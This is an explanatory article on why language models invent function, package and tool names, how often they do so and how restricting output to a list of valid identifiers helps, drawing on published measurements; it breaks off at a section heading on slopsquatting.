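# Invented identifiers in language model applications, and how restricting output to a list of valid items prevents them

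## What counts as an invented identifier

An invented identifier is a name in a language model's output that refers to nothing, such as a function no one wrote, a package no one published, or a record number with no record behind it. Researchers usually call it a hallucinated identifier. The problem occurs wherever software acts on a model's output, as when a coding assistant names a function or package, or a customer-service system names the account or ticket to open. A made-up name usually breaks the next step. If it is a package name, an attacker can also publish malicious code under it and wait for someone to install it. In many of these applications the real names are already in a list, so the application can restrict the model's output to that list. How much this helps depends on which mistakes count as inventions, and the word "hallucination" covers several kinds that behave quite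 differently.

### How a model writes a name

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The prediction is a probability distribution. In the book's example, the word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with probability 0.33, and otherwise "your" or "that". To generate text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, without looking anything up. Real models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a long function name usually comes out in several pieces.

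The prompt is the text that the model starts from, and it can contain a question, instructions, documentation or all of these. Applications that need to process the answer by machine often add an output schema, which describes the form the answer must take. For example, a schema might require a record with one field, `function_name`, whose value is a string. This schema guarantees that the field contains a string but doesn't restrict which string.

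In retrieval-augmented generation, the application searches a collection of documents, puts the relevant ones into the prompt, and has the model answer from them. Jurafsky and Martin present it as a response to the weaknesses of answering from memory, including that a model is static after training and wasn't trained on private data. Retrieval gives the model better material, but the model still writes the answer token by token and can produce a name that appears in none of the documents.

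### Identifiers, valid sets and a small repository

An identifier is a string that refers to one particular item in a system, such as a function name, a package name or a customer number. The valid set is all the identifiers that exist in the system in question at the moment of use. Both the system and the moment matter in the hard cases below.

Only some tasks have a valid set. If a developer asks a model to write and name a new function, any sensible name will do, preferably one not already in use. But if the developer asks which existing function does a certain job, the model has to select the answer from the functions already in the code. Tasks of this second kind are retrieval-style tasks, by analogy with search engines, which choose documents from an existing collection. Language models handle many of these tasks, using the same word-by-word procedure they use to write a poem.

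For example, a code-search assistant for a small Python repository might have a valid set of four function names: `get_user`, `get_user_by_email`, `get_order` and `list_orders`. A developer has a customer's numeric ID and asks which function loads the account. The right answer is `get_user`, which takes an ID. The following four answers are wrong.

| Answer | What it refers to | In the valid set? | Kind of error |
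|---|---|---|---|
| `get_user_by_id` | nothing | no | invented name |
| `get_user_model` | a function in Django, a Python web framework that this repository does not use | no | real name from another system |
| `getUser` | nothing, but it is `get_user` in another spelling style | no | near miss in spelling |
| `get_user_by_email` | a function in the repository | yes | valid but wrong |

A typical invented identifier is `get_user_by_id`, a function that doesn't exist in the repository. It follows the pattern of `get_user_by_email` and describes exactly what the developer wants, so a reviewer who doesn't know the repository would approve it.

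The line between an invented name and a name from another system is less clear than it looks in the table. Many other repositories must contain a function called `get_user_by_id`, but the name is invented here because the answer refers to this repository, where nothing has that name. `get_user_model` is different if the answer imports it from Django, since it then refers to something real in the wrong place. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), a benchmark of coding requests that no one can satisfy, has a separate category for such cases, such as a request to use a JavaScript library in Python. The same thing happens within a single library. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) studied models that update old Android code. One model called `setStreamType` on an object that has no such method, although an older Android class does. The researchers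 call this error a misplaced member.

An application often cannot distinguish an identifier the model made up from one it took from somewhere else, and may not need to. It has a closed vocabulary, which is a list of the only identifiers an output field should contain. Any string absent from that list is an unlisted identifier, whatever its origin. The distinction matters when someone counts hallucinations, because an unlisted name may belong to a legitimate product that the list omits, as *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (2026) points out for a catalogue of engineering tools.

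Near misses are strictly a kind of invention, since `getUser` refers to nothing in the repository, but they have their own row because the intended item is often recoverable. Whether a variant spelling is an error depends on the system. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*, the command that installs Python packages treats `Awesome_Package` and `awesome-package` as the same name, but names inside Python code are case-sensitive.

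Automatically replacing an unlisted name with the closest spelling on the list can select the wrong item. In the small repository, `get_user_by_id` is four single-character edits away from `get_user_by_email` and six from `get_user`, so the repair would replace an invented name, which causes an obvious error, with a valid but wrong one, which may not cause any error. Similar spelling also becomes weaker evidence of the intended name as the list grows. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, examined 104 package names that all five models in his study invented. Fifty-four were one edit away from a registered package, and 81 were within two. He discounts the second figure because PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, has about 857,000 names and npm, its JavaScript counterpart, has 4.2 million, so nearly any plausible string is within two edits of a registered name.

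Researchers disagree about how much the term "hallucination" covers, and *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) notes that the field has no universally accepted taxonomy. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed, which includes invented names, invented parameters of real functions and wrong data types. Dasu and colleagues propose imagining a flawless debugger that has to keep the libraries and facts the code relies on, and asking if it could still repair the code. A faulty loop bound is an ordinary error because it can be fixed this way, while an import of a nonexistent module is a hallucination because the only fix is to import something else.

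The test is useful, but it gives inconsistent results for names that are valid but wrong. Dasu and colleagues count a real but unsuitable function as an ordinary error if it could satisfy some interpretation of the request, and as a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function lacks. Under that rule, `get_user_by_email` might change from an ordinary error to a hallucination when the assistant adds "this also accepts a numeric ID". Checking only whether the name is in the valid set avoids this problem, but it doesn't detect the false claim about the function.

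### Two hard cases

A Python package can have one name for installation and another for import. To use Pillow, a popular image-processing library, a developer installs `Pillow` and then writes `import PIL`. Pillow began as a copy of an older library called PIL and kept the old import name so that existing code would still work. Most packages use one name for both purposes, but the Python Packaging User Guide stresses that this is only a convention, which the registry does not enforce. Several packages can even supply the same import name.

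`PIL` is not an invented identifier in an import statement, even if the registry has no package of that name. Import names and installable packages have separate valid sets, and a string has to be judged against the set for the position it occupies. A checker that looks up every import in the package registry will report some valid names as invented, and several checkers have done so. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes such a checker, attributes most of its mistakes to mismatches like `PIL` and `cv2` (the import name of the OpenCV library), and corrects them with a hand-made table of 24 entries. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) found almost no invented packages on realistic prompts after allowing for known aliases. Churilov had to withdraw 26 names from an earlier list of shared inventions because they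 came only from correct import statements.

His revised rule fits the definition well. A name that appears only in import statements is not an invention if it maps to a real package, but a name that appears even once in an install command is still suspect, because installing it fetches whatever someone has registered under exactly that string. The ambiguity may shrink with time, because Cannon (2025) proposed in *PEP 794* a metadata field in which a Python project can declare its import names, and the *PEP 794* discussion ended in approval.

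Suppose the repository also had a function `find_user` until a developer removed it yesterday, and the assistant recommends it today. The name is outdated, not made up. The model may have seen it in training, or the application may have put last week's documentation into the prompt. Some authors therefore treat this case separately. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) distinguishes components that have disappeared from components that a model fabricated.

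Distinguishing outdated names from fabricated ones helps with diagnosis, since newer documentation fixes an outdated name but may not fix a fabricated one. But whether a name is valid depends on what exists when it is used. `find_user` no longer refers to anything, and a call to it fails just as a call to `get_user_by_id` would, so it counts as invented, even if that word sounds odd. Deprecated functions still work, though their maintainers want to retire them, so they don't count as invented until someone deletes them. They are common in model output. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study by Wang and colleagues in which 25% to 38% of the relevant calls across eight Python libraries were to deprecated functions.

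A package name can also become real after a model invents it. Churilov judges each name as of the moment the model generated it, so these names still count as inventions. Of the 2,282 invented names in his data, 25 became real packages within about six months. A checker that consulted the registry today and ignored registration dates would accept all 25.

An application's copy of the valid set can also be out of date. If the assistant's closed vocabulary dates from last week, it still includes the deleted function `find_user`, so that name passes every check against the list. It also omits a valid function that a colleague added this morning.

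### Checking existence and checking rightness

A program can check whether a name exists using only the name and the valid set, without the developer's question. Tileria and colleagues built such a checker for Android code. They extracted every public class, constant and method from the official specification into a table, so the checker can verify a method call by looking it up. They tested it on the output of two models that each had to update 51 pieces of outdated code. Everything the checker flagged as nonexistent was in fact nonexistent, a precision of 1.00. A language model given the same job had a precision of 0.67 on one model's code and 0.50 on the other's, so up to half of its flags were wrong. The study is small and uses a single judge model, but the result is what one would expect, since the checker looks names up in the specification while the judge model estimates whether they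 exist.

The lookup still missed some invented identifiers, catching 73% of them for one model and 90% for the other. Some of those it missed were methods whose names exist but with different parameters from the ones the model supplied. Such a method counts as invented only if the identifier includes the parameter types as well as the name, so anyone building a valid set has to decide whether it does. A checker must also know which set to consult. For `x.get_user()`, that depends on what `x` is, which in Python may not be known until the program runs. This is partly why Miranda-Pena and colleagues estimate that tools which read code without running it could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and the dataset.

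An invented name can also pass the check by luck. One model in the study by Dasu and colleagues recommended installing `pywfm` to read waveform files from an oscilloscope. A package called `pywfm` does exist, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. The model apparently invented a package whose name was already in use, so its answer was valid but wrong. An attacker can cause the same result deliberately by registering an invented name. Hillah and colleagues note that a plain registry lookup cannot detect the invention after that.

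Whether a name is the right one depends on the request, so a list of valid names is not enough to determine it. Recognizing that `get_user_by_email` is wrong for a developer who has a numeric ID requires knowing what the developer has, what the function accepts and perhaps what the developer is trying to do. Such errors can be a substantial share of the total. In the Android study, one of the models produced 36 invalid updates, and 15 of them contained no invented symbol. Dasu and colleagues classify 43% of the hallucinations in their benchmark as code that uses only real packages and functions, and would run, but comes with a false claim about what it does. That share depends heavily on their choice of requests, many of which ask for mathematical impossibilities, so it is not a reliable estimate for everyday programming.

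Most factual errors of language models resemble the rightness problem. Jurafsky and Martin define hallucination in general as a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world, and *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes logical contradictions. To check a model's claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy, someone has to find a trustworthy source, work out what the claim means and decide whether the source supports it, and can make a mistake at any step. There is no finite list of true sentences to compare the claim with. The model's own confidence helps little because it tracks accuracy poorly.

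A function name is invented if the code in the repository doesn't define it. The list of defined functions is finite and machine-readable, so a program can reject an undefined name such as `get_user_by_id` before any developer sees it. `get_user_by_email` is defined but is the wrong function for this task. To reject it automatically, someone would have to write a test that passes in a customer ID and expects an account back, which requires already knowing what the right function should do.

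## Why language models produce names that do not exist

A language model writes both `get_user` and `get_user_by_id` token by token, without looking either up, so it can produce an invented name when the name's tokens are probable enough. Five causes can make those tokens probable, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Names built from familiar parts

Programmers name things by convention, and a model learns the conventions along with the names. The probability it assigns to a name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. Suppose a question includes a numeric ID, and the model gives `_by` a probability of 0.5 after `get_user` and `_id` a probability of 0.9 after `get_user_by`. It will then extend `get_user` to `get_user_by_id` 45% of the time. Both steps are good predictions about code in general, but neither depends on whether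 the user's repository has such a function, unless training or the prompt has shifted the probabilities. Consistent naming in a codebase may make invented names more likely, because the real names suggest others that fit the same pattern but do not exist.

*Names Can Hurt* describes a small test in which a model received ten requests, each naming a made-up package. The model proposed only one of the ten names unchanged. For six others it substituted real packages, such as `pdfplumber`. It answered a request for `fastyamlparser` with `fastyaml` and one for `fastvectorai` with `fastvector`, both new made-up names built from parts of the requested ones.

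The 17 models in the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues fabricated answers to 94% of prompts about nonexistent npm packages and 87% of prompts about nonexistent Rust packages, against 42% of prompts based on impossible complexity claims, machine-learning limits or security myths. Ten of the twelve npm prompts led at least 16 of the models to fabricate an answer. Nonexistent packages are harder to detect because a plausible name, unlike a request that contradicts a known theorem, contains nothing a model can identify as false.

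In both tests the user supplied the made-up name, so the tests mainly show that models mistake made-up names for real ones when the names follow conventions. The 104 package names that all five of Churilov's models invented are better evidence that models also follow these conventions when they invent names themselves. Five models would rarely invent the same name through random errors, but would do so repeatedly if they shared the same conventions.

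### Facts that follow no pattern

Naming conventions make the wrong name probable, but the model would often produce the right one if it had learned it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) analyses facts that a model cannot work out from other facts, with birthdays as the main example. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. Many identifiers are similar, because a programmer who wrote `list_orders` could just as well have written `get_orders`, and no one can tell which name they chose without seeing the code.

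The argument concerns base models, which have been through only pretraining, the stage that fits a model's probabilities to a large body of text. Divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Then set a test in which half the strings come from the training distribution and the other half are random errors. The model serves as the judge, accepting a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

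rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the strings it accepts and the share of the training text those strings make up.

To see why the bound holds, suppose the model wrongly accepts a tenth of all errors. It gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates one of them more than a tenth of the time. Now suppose it wrongly rejects valid strings that make up a tenth of the training text. If it is well calibrated, it still gives about a tenth of its probability to the strings it rejects. The valid strings among them account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid strings and errors each make up half of the test.

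Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because ordinary text rarely contains that answer.

For facts with no pattern at all, there is a more concrete bound. It assumes that each question has one right answer, drawn uniformly at random from a set of candidates and independently of every other question. Let s be the singleton rate, which is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Then, with probability at least 99%,

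error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong candidates for any question. The singleton rate comes in through an estimator due to Alan Turing: the share of a sample that appears exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of the training examples are singletons, about a fifth of future questions will be ones whose answer the model has never seen, and it has to guess.

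Suppose there are 100 million training examples about which function does what, a singleton rate of 20%, and at least 1,000 plausible wrong names per question. The two middle terms are then 0.002 and about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated base model errs at least 18% of the time. The bound counts every incorrect answer, so some of those errors would be real names that are wrong for the question.

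Real names often follow conventions, so they don't fit the assumption of uniform randomness. These conventions make some correct names easy to guess, so a model can make fewer errors than the bound suggests. They also concentrate its wrong guesses on a few conventional names. However, Kalai and colleagues expect mistakes in the training text to raise error rates.

Kalai and colleagues also stress that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never invents anything. Commercial models go through post-training, in which developers turn a base model into an assistant. This stage could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".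 If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a function name correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90%, and the same guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of −8. Vempala (2025), in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, recommends the same kind of scoring and says that post-training currently penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. The arithmetic shows that there is an incentive to guess, but it is harder to say how much of the invention in current models this incentive explains, because Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under both scoring rules and compare the results.

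### How models recognize familiar names

A model can abstain selectively only if its internal activity distinguishes names it has learned about from names it hasn't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies such a signal using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, some of which match recognizable concepts. Some components indicated whether the model could recall facts about an entity. When the researchers changed these components, the model refused questions about familiar entities and invented attributes for unfamiliar ones that it would otherwise have declined to describe. The components came from a base model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training reuses a signal from pretraining.

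Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They found a group of "can't answer" components that seems to be active by default in every conversation. Michael Batkin is an unfamiliar name, so when someone asks which sport he plays, those components stay active and the model apologizes. When the question is about Michael Jordan, components for known entities suppress the "can't answer" components, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-entity components for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

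The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, but credited Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, with a famous paper he didn't write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-entity components even though the model had no reliable answer. When the researchers suppressed those components strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Similarly, a model may recognize the name of a popular library and answer with a function that the library doesn't have, but this is a conjecture, since these examples concern people. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they needed unnaturally strong interventions, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

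Some evidence points to usable signals in code as well. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) cites several studies that link internal states to hallucination, and notes that this link allows detection in both text and code with some accuracy. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which models seemed to encode that a question was unanswerable but still invented an answer, which suggests that the signal at least sometimes exists without controlling the output.

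### Names from another version

A model can also accurately reproduce a name that is no longer valid. The statistical argument doesn't cover this case well. It builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026) explains that this framework treats anything in the distribution of source documents as a fact. If those documents include `find_user`, the name remains a fact after a developer deletes the function, so a model could match its training text perfectly and still recommend it. Names from another version of a library or another programming language cause the same problem. *PackMonitor* (2026) therefore counts packages from an incompatible ecosystem as hallucinations.

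Putting the current names in the prompt only partly solves the problem. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that call tools such as a weather service, on about 1,000 requests. Every prompt included one correct tool, but in one condition they replaced it with an equivalent tool under a different name. Two small open models chose a wrong or unavailable tool 19% to 23% of the time with the standard names and 48% to 50% after the replacement. These rates include both real but unsuitable tools and names absent from the list.

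To find out why, Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and sampled ten answers to each request. Across six models, the most common tool name made up between 61% and 78% of the answers on average, so the models had strong preferences even without a list. Errors rose with the strength of the preference when the list used a different name, but stayed low regardless of its strength when the list used the preferred name. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could detect this conflict with about 86% accuracy. Among the conflicting requests in Llama 3.1 8B, the top fifth by conflict score had an error rate of 81%, compared with 20% for the bottom fifth.

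Some existing remedies reinforce the model's tendency to use the old names. The five methods that Qi and colleagues tested reduced errors under the standard names by an average of 8 percentage points, but raised them by 2 to 9 points after the tool replacement. Their own method, which increases the model's attention to the tool list when the classifier detects a conflict, lowered average errors across all conditions by 23.6 points. This supports the explanation, because errors fell when the model gave more weight to the current list.

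### Long random strings

A record ID such as a UUID, a standard 36-character string of mostly random digits and letters, has no meaning or convention for the model to go by, so the model has to copy it from the prompt. Models seem to do this by finding an earlier place in the text that resembles the last few tokens they wrote, then outputting whatever came next there.

The strongest models now mostly copy long random strings correctly, despite the common claim that models garble them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, asked models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to copy strings of up to 3,000 characters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but failed on long runs of the same letter because every position looks alike. They sometimes stopped early and sometimes continued far too long.

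In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with repeated patterns. They built 1,000-character strings by repeating a short block, then changed some characters at random. The models copied a string less accurately when more of its repeated blocks remained intact.

Neither study tested record IDs, but the mechanism suggests that copying is more likely to go wrong when IDs share segments. Suppose a prompt lists `a91f-77c2-e4` and `b03d-77c2-19`. A model copying the first ID could reach `77c2`, continue from the second ID, and produce `a91f-77c2-19`, which belongs to no record. A strong model should copy a single UUID safely, but hundreds of IDs with shared segments are riskier. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names or simple numbers significantly improved Claude's precision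 in retrieval tasks by reducing hallucinations. It gives no figures and doesn't separate copying errors from choosing the wrong record, so it is weak evidence about copying.

### Fields that require an answer

Sometimes the application prevents the model from giving the right answer. Suppose a developer asks which function in the small repository deletes an account. There isn't one, but the output schema requires a string in `function_name` and provides no place for an apology like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku gave when it declined to answer about Michael Batkin. If software enforces the schema, the model can't start with "I apologize" and has to put something after `"function_name":`. The most probable string is a conventional name such as `delete_user`.

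Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a similar situation in *The Reasoning Trap*. They wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one version, the prompt offered only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a weather question, and instructed the model to reason and then call a function. Qwen3-32B, an open model, failed on 47% of these requests with its reasoning mode off. It failed on 5% in the other version, which offered no tools and gave no such instruction. The instruction to make a call may explain some of the difference, but the requests were also worded differently, and using the irrelevant tool counted as a failure too.

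### Reasoning training and invented tools

In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training models to reason, that is, to write out intermediate steps before answering, made them call missing tools more often.

| Model | Failures with no tool offered | Failures with an irrelevant tool offered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tool tasks without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
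| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tool tasks with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The Qwen2.5-7B results are the most informative because the two training runs used the same data and rewards and differed only in the reasoning step. Training on mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also raised the failure rates. Yin and colleagues suggest that rewarding confident chains of reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content. When no tool was offered, explicitly instructing the worst model not to use unlisted tools lowered its failure rate only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest refusals cut the rate to 55.8%, but also made the model worse at tasks for which it had the right tools.

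These figures don't show that reasoning models in general invent more tool names. All the models are small, and in the version with no tools the user asks for the missing tool by name, so the model accepts that name rather than inventing one. With no tool offered, switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B added only about four failures in 296 requests. Even with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B failed far less often than standard Qwen2.5-7B did without it. Reasoning training can make the problem much worse, but other improvements can evidently outweigh that effect.

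### What better models remove

Better models make fewer of these errors when the names are public and stable. Some facts that appear once in a smaller training set appear many times in a larger one, and post-training can make models better at declining to answer when they are unsure. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less. Copying errors also look fixable. Guo and colleagues constructed a two-layer model that tracks positions instead of matching context, so it can copy any string up to a chosen length, even a repetitive one.

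Outdated names are more persistent. Qi and colleagues also ran their test on four recent strong models, which chose a wrong or unavailable tool 4% to 9% of the time under the standard names and 20% to 31% of the time after the tool replacement. Retraining updates a model's knowledge, but software keeps changing afterwards, and a stronger memory of the old name may be harder to override.

Training on public text can't teach a model of any size the names in a private repository. A company could train a model on its own code, but what the model learned would start to go out of date the next time someone renamed a function. Otherwise the names have to come from the prompt or from a search of the code, and the model still has to use them instead of the conventional names it learned in training. A better model doesn't help with a required field either, because only the application's developer can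 add a way to answer "none".

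## How often models invent package names

Package names are the best-measured type of invented identifier, because public registries list every valid name, so a program can check millions of names against them. The same lists let a system such as *PackMonitor* block unlisted names as the model generates text. Published rates of invented names range from about 2% to over 60%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers choose the requests and count the names, and the rest comes from differences between models.

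### The 2024 baseline

The first large study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), tested 16 models on Python and 14 of them also on JavaScript. Each model received 19,200 requests per language, which produced 576,000 code samples in total. Half the requests were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from any install commands in the samples, then asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original request. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a January 2024 copy of the registry's list.

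The models gave 2.23 million package names, and 19.7% of them were invented. The invented names included 205,474 distinct ones. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of their names on average, and the open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26% for Python and 36% for JavaScript.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had led to an invented name and repeated each one ten times to see whether the name came back. It returned all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. The model must give the names that always returned a high probability every time, so they can't be the result of unlucky random draws. This explains why restricting the model to its more probable tokens didn't help, and even slightly raised the rate of invented names.

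Only 0.17% of the invented Python names belonged to packages that had disappeared from the registry, so outdated names were a minor cause. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages. Few were misspellings, as nearly half were at least six single-character edits away from any real package name. Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from only one of the 16 models.

### Five models in 2026

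Churilov gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers, one from each model for each request. He extracted names from the install commands and import statements in the answers. In November he checked the names against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, using two lookup methods per registry. He counted a name as invented if no lookup found it or if its package was newer than the answer.

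| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

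GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer. This can happen when a model declines many requests, because declined requests add no package mentions but still count in the per-answer denominator. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 requests. The first answers all of them and mentions 600 packages, including 24 invented ones in 20 different answers. Its rate is 4% per mention (24 of 600) and 2% per answer (20 of 1,000). The second declines 300 requests and mentions 400 packages in the rest, including 20 invented ones in 16 different answers. Its rate is 5% per mention (20 of 400) but 1.6% per answer (16 of 1,000).

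GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for 31.5% of the requests, compared with 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Excluding those answers, about 3.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's answers contain an invented name, compared with 2.4% of Haiku's. These rates per answer are more useful for estimating how often developers will encounter an invented name. The rate per mention is more useful for deciding whether to trust a given name.

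When every mention of a package name is counted, all five models tested in 2026 have invention rates between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier version of these results as evidence that rates haven't improved since the first study. That is about right for commercial models overall, but the Python and JavaScript rates moved in opposite directions. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.59% of its Python names and 4.00% of its JavaScript names. The lowest rates in 2026 are 4.38% for Python and 1.67% for JavaScript. All 14 models tested in both languages in 2024 did worse in JavaScript than in Python, while all five in 2026 did worse in Python.

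Churilov suggests that Python's more varied naming styles give a model more ways to build a plausible wrong name. But some of the gap may come from how he measured it. He used a table of about 1,157 entries to exclude import names that map to real packages, so rarer import names missing from the table still count as inventions, which mainly affects Python.

The 2024 and 2026 results are also less comparable than the shared requests suggest. Spracklen and colleagues told the models that their list of helpful packages had to begin with a package name, even when the question needed no package. This instruction creates the same problem as a required field, and it probably raised the 2024 rates. It could also explain why Stack Overflow questions, many of which need no package, led to more invention than the model-written requests in 29 of the 30 tests in 2024. In 2026 the Stack Overflow questions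 led to less invention, with 2.3% to 3.1% of mentions invented, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% for the model-written requests.

The best open models no longer invent package names much more often than commercial models, since DeepSeek V3.2 is open and its rate is similar to theirs, but a large gap remains for small open models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by asking them to recommend packages in four programming languages. The models invented between 16% and 48% of the names.

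How often a model invents names can depend more on the request than on the model. In the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues, many requests name a package or feature that doesn't exist. On these, models with up to 7 billion parameters treated the invented item as real 88% of the time, and models with at least 80 billion did so 61% of the time. Across the whole benchmark, the request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model 15%. Presenting a task as routine work instead of asking a question raised the rate by 21 percentage points. A rate of 4% therefore describes ordinary requests, and a developer who has picked up a made-up name from a colleague or a forum faces a much higher rate.

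### How measurements go wrong

Churilov corrected his results in the fourth version of his paper, lowering every model's rate by about a fifth. In earlier versions, he had checked answers from April 2026 against lists of package names from 2025, so packages published in between counted as inventions. He had also counted import names such as `PIL` as package names.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections reduced the number of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed, 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, and the remaining 12 were unresolved cases and a spelling variant. Import names were the largest correction for every model, although they involved only 54 distinct names. Correct code imported a few popular libraries so often that they distorted the totals.

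Python's standard library causes a similar error. Modules such as `os` and `math` come with the language, so the registry has no packages for them and a simple lookup counts them as invented. Djire and colleagues found that this raised the average Python rate of their models from 24.7% to 32.3% under ordinary sampling, and by as much as 9.4 percentage points when the models revised their own answers. It also changed which remedy had the lower rate. Counted correctly, the rate was 19.0% with self-revision and 19.3% when the models always chose the most probable token, but the error raised these rates to 28.4% and 27.4%. The researchers say earlier evaluations made this mistake, but they measured its size only on their own models. None of the candidate names in Churilov's data was a standard-library module.

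A program that checks for invented packages must first extract the names from the answer, and it can pick up words that aren't package names. An early version of the checker in *Names Can Hurt* searched the whole response and collected `github` from ordinary prose and `np`, the usual abbreviation for the NumPy library. When one user typed a sentence that ended in "flask and pandas", the checker reported `and` as an invented package. This version still flagged a name after a retry on 79% of requests. The share fell to 57% after the developers repaired the extraction, and to about 29% after they also handled import names and updated the classifier software. The sets of requests overlapped but were not identical, so the exact drop is uncertain, but checker errors evidently caused most of the original 79%.

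A few long answers can also dominate a rate that pools all mentions. Suppose one answer lists ten packages, all invented, and nine other answers list one real package each. The pooled rate is 10 of 19, or 53%, while the average of the ten answers' rates is 10%. In the study by Djire and colleagues, the smallest Qwen model invented 63% of its Rust packages when all mentions were pooled and 40% when the rates were averaged across answers. The pooled rate is the right one for assessing how many false names a model produces overall, but it overstates the share a typical user sees.

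Other errors make the rates too low. Churilov read only the first package in each Python install command and skipped other ways of declaring packages, such as requirements files. The requests have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. An invented name also passes as real if someone has already registered it, which is why Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. But mistakes such as counting standard-library modules inflate the rates, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

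### Slopsquatting

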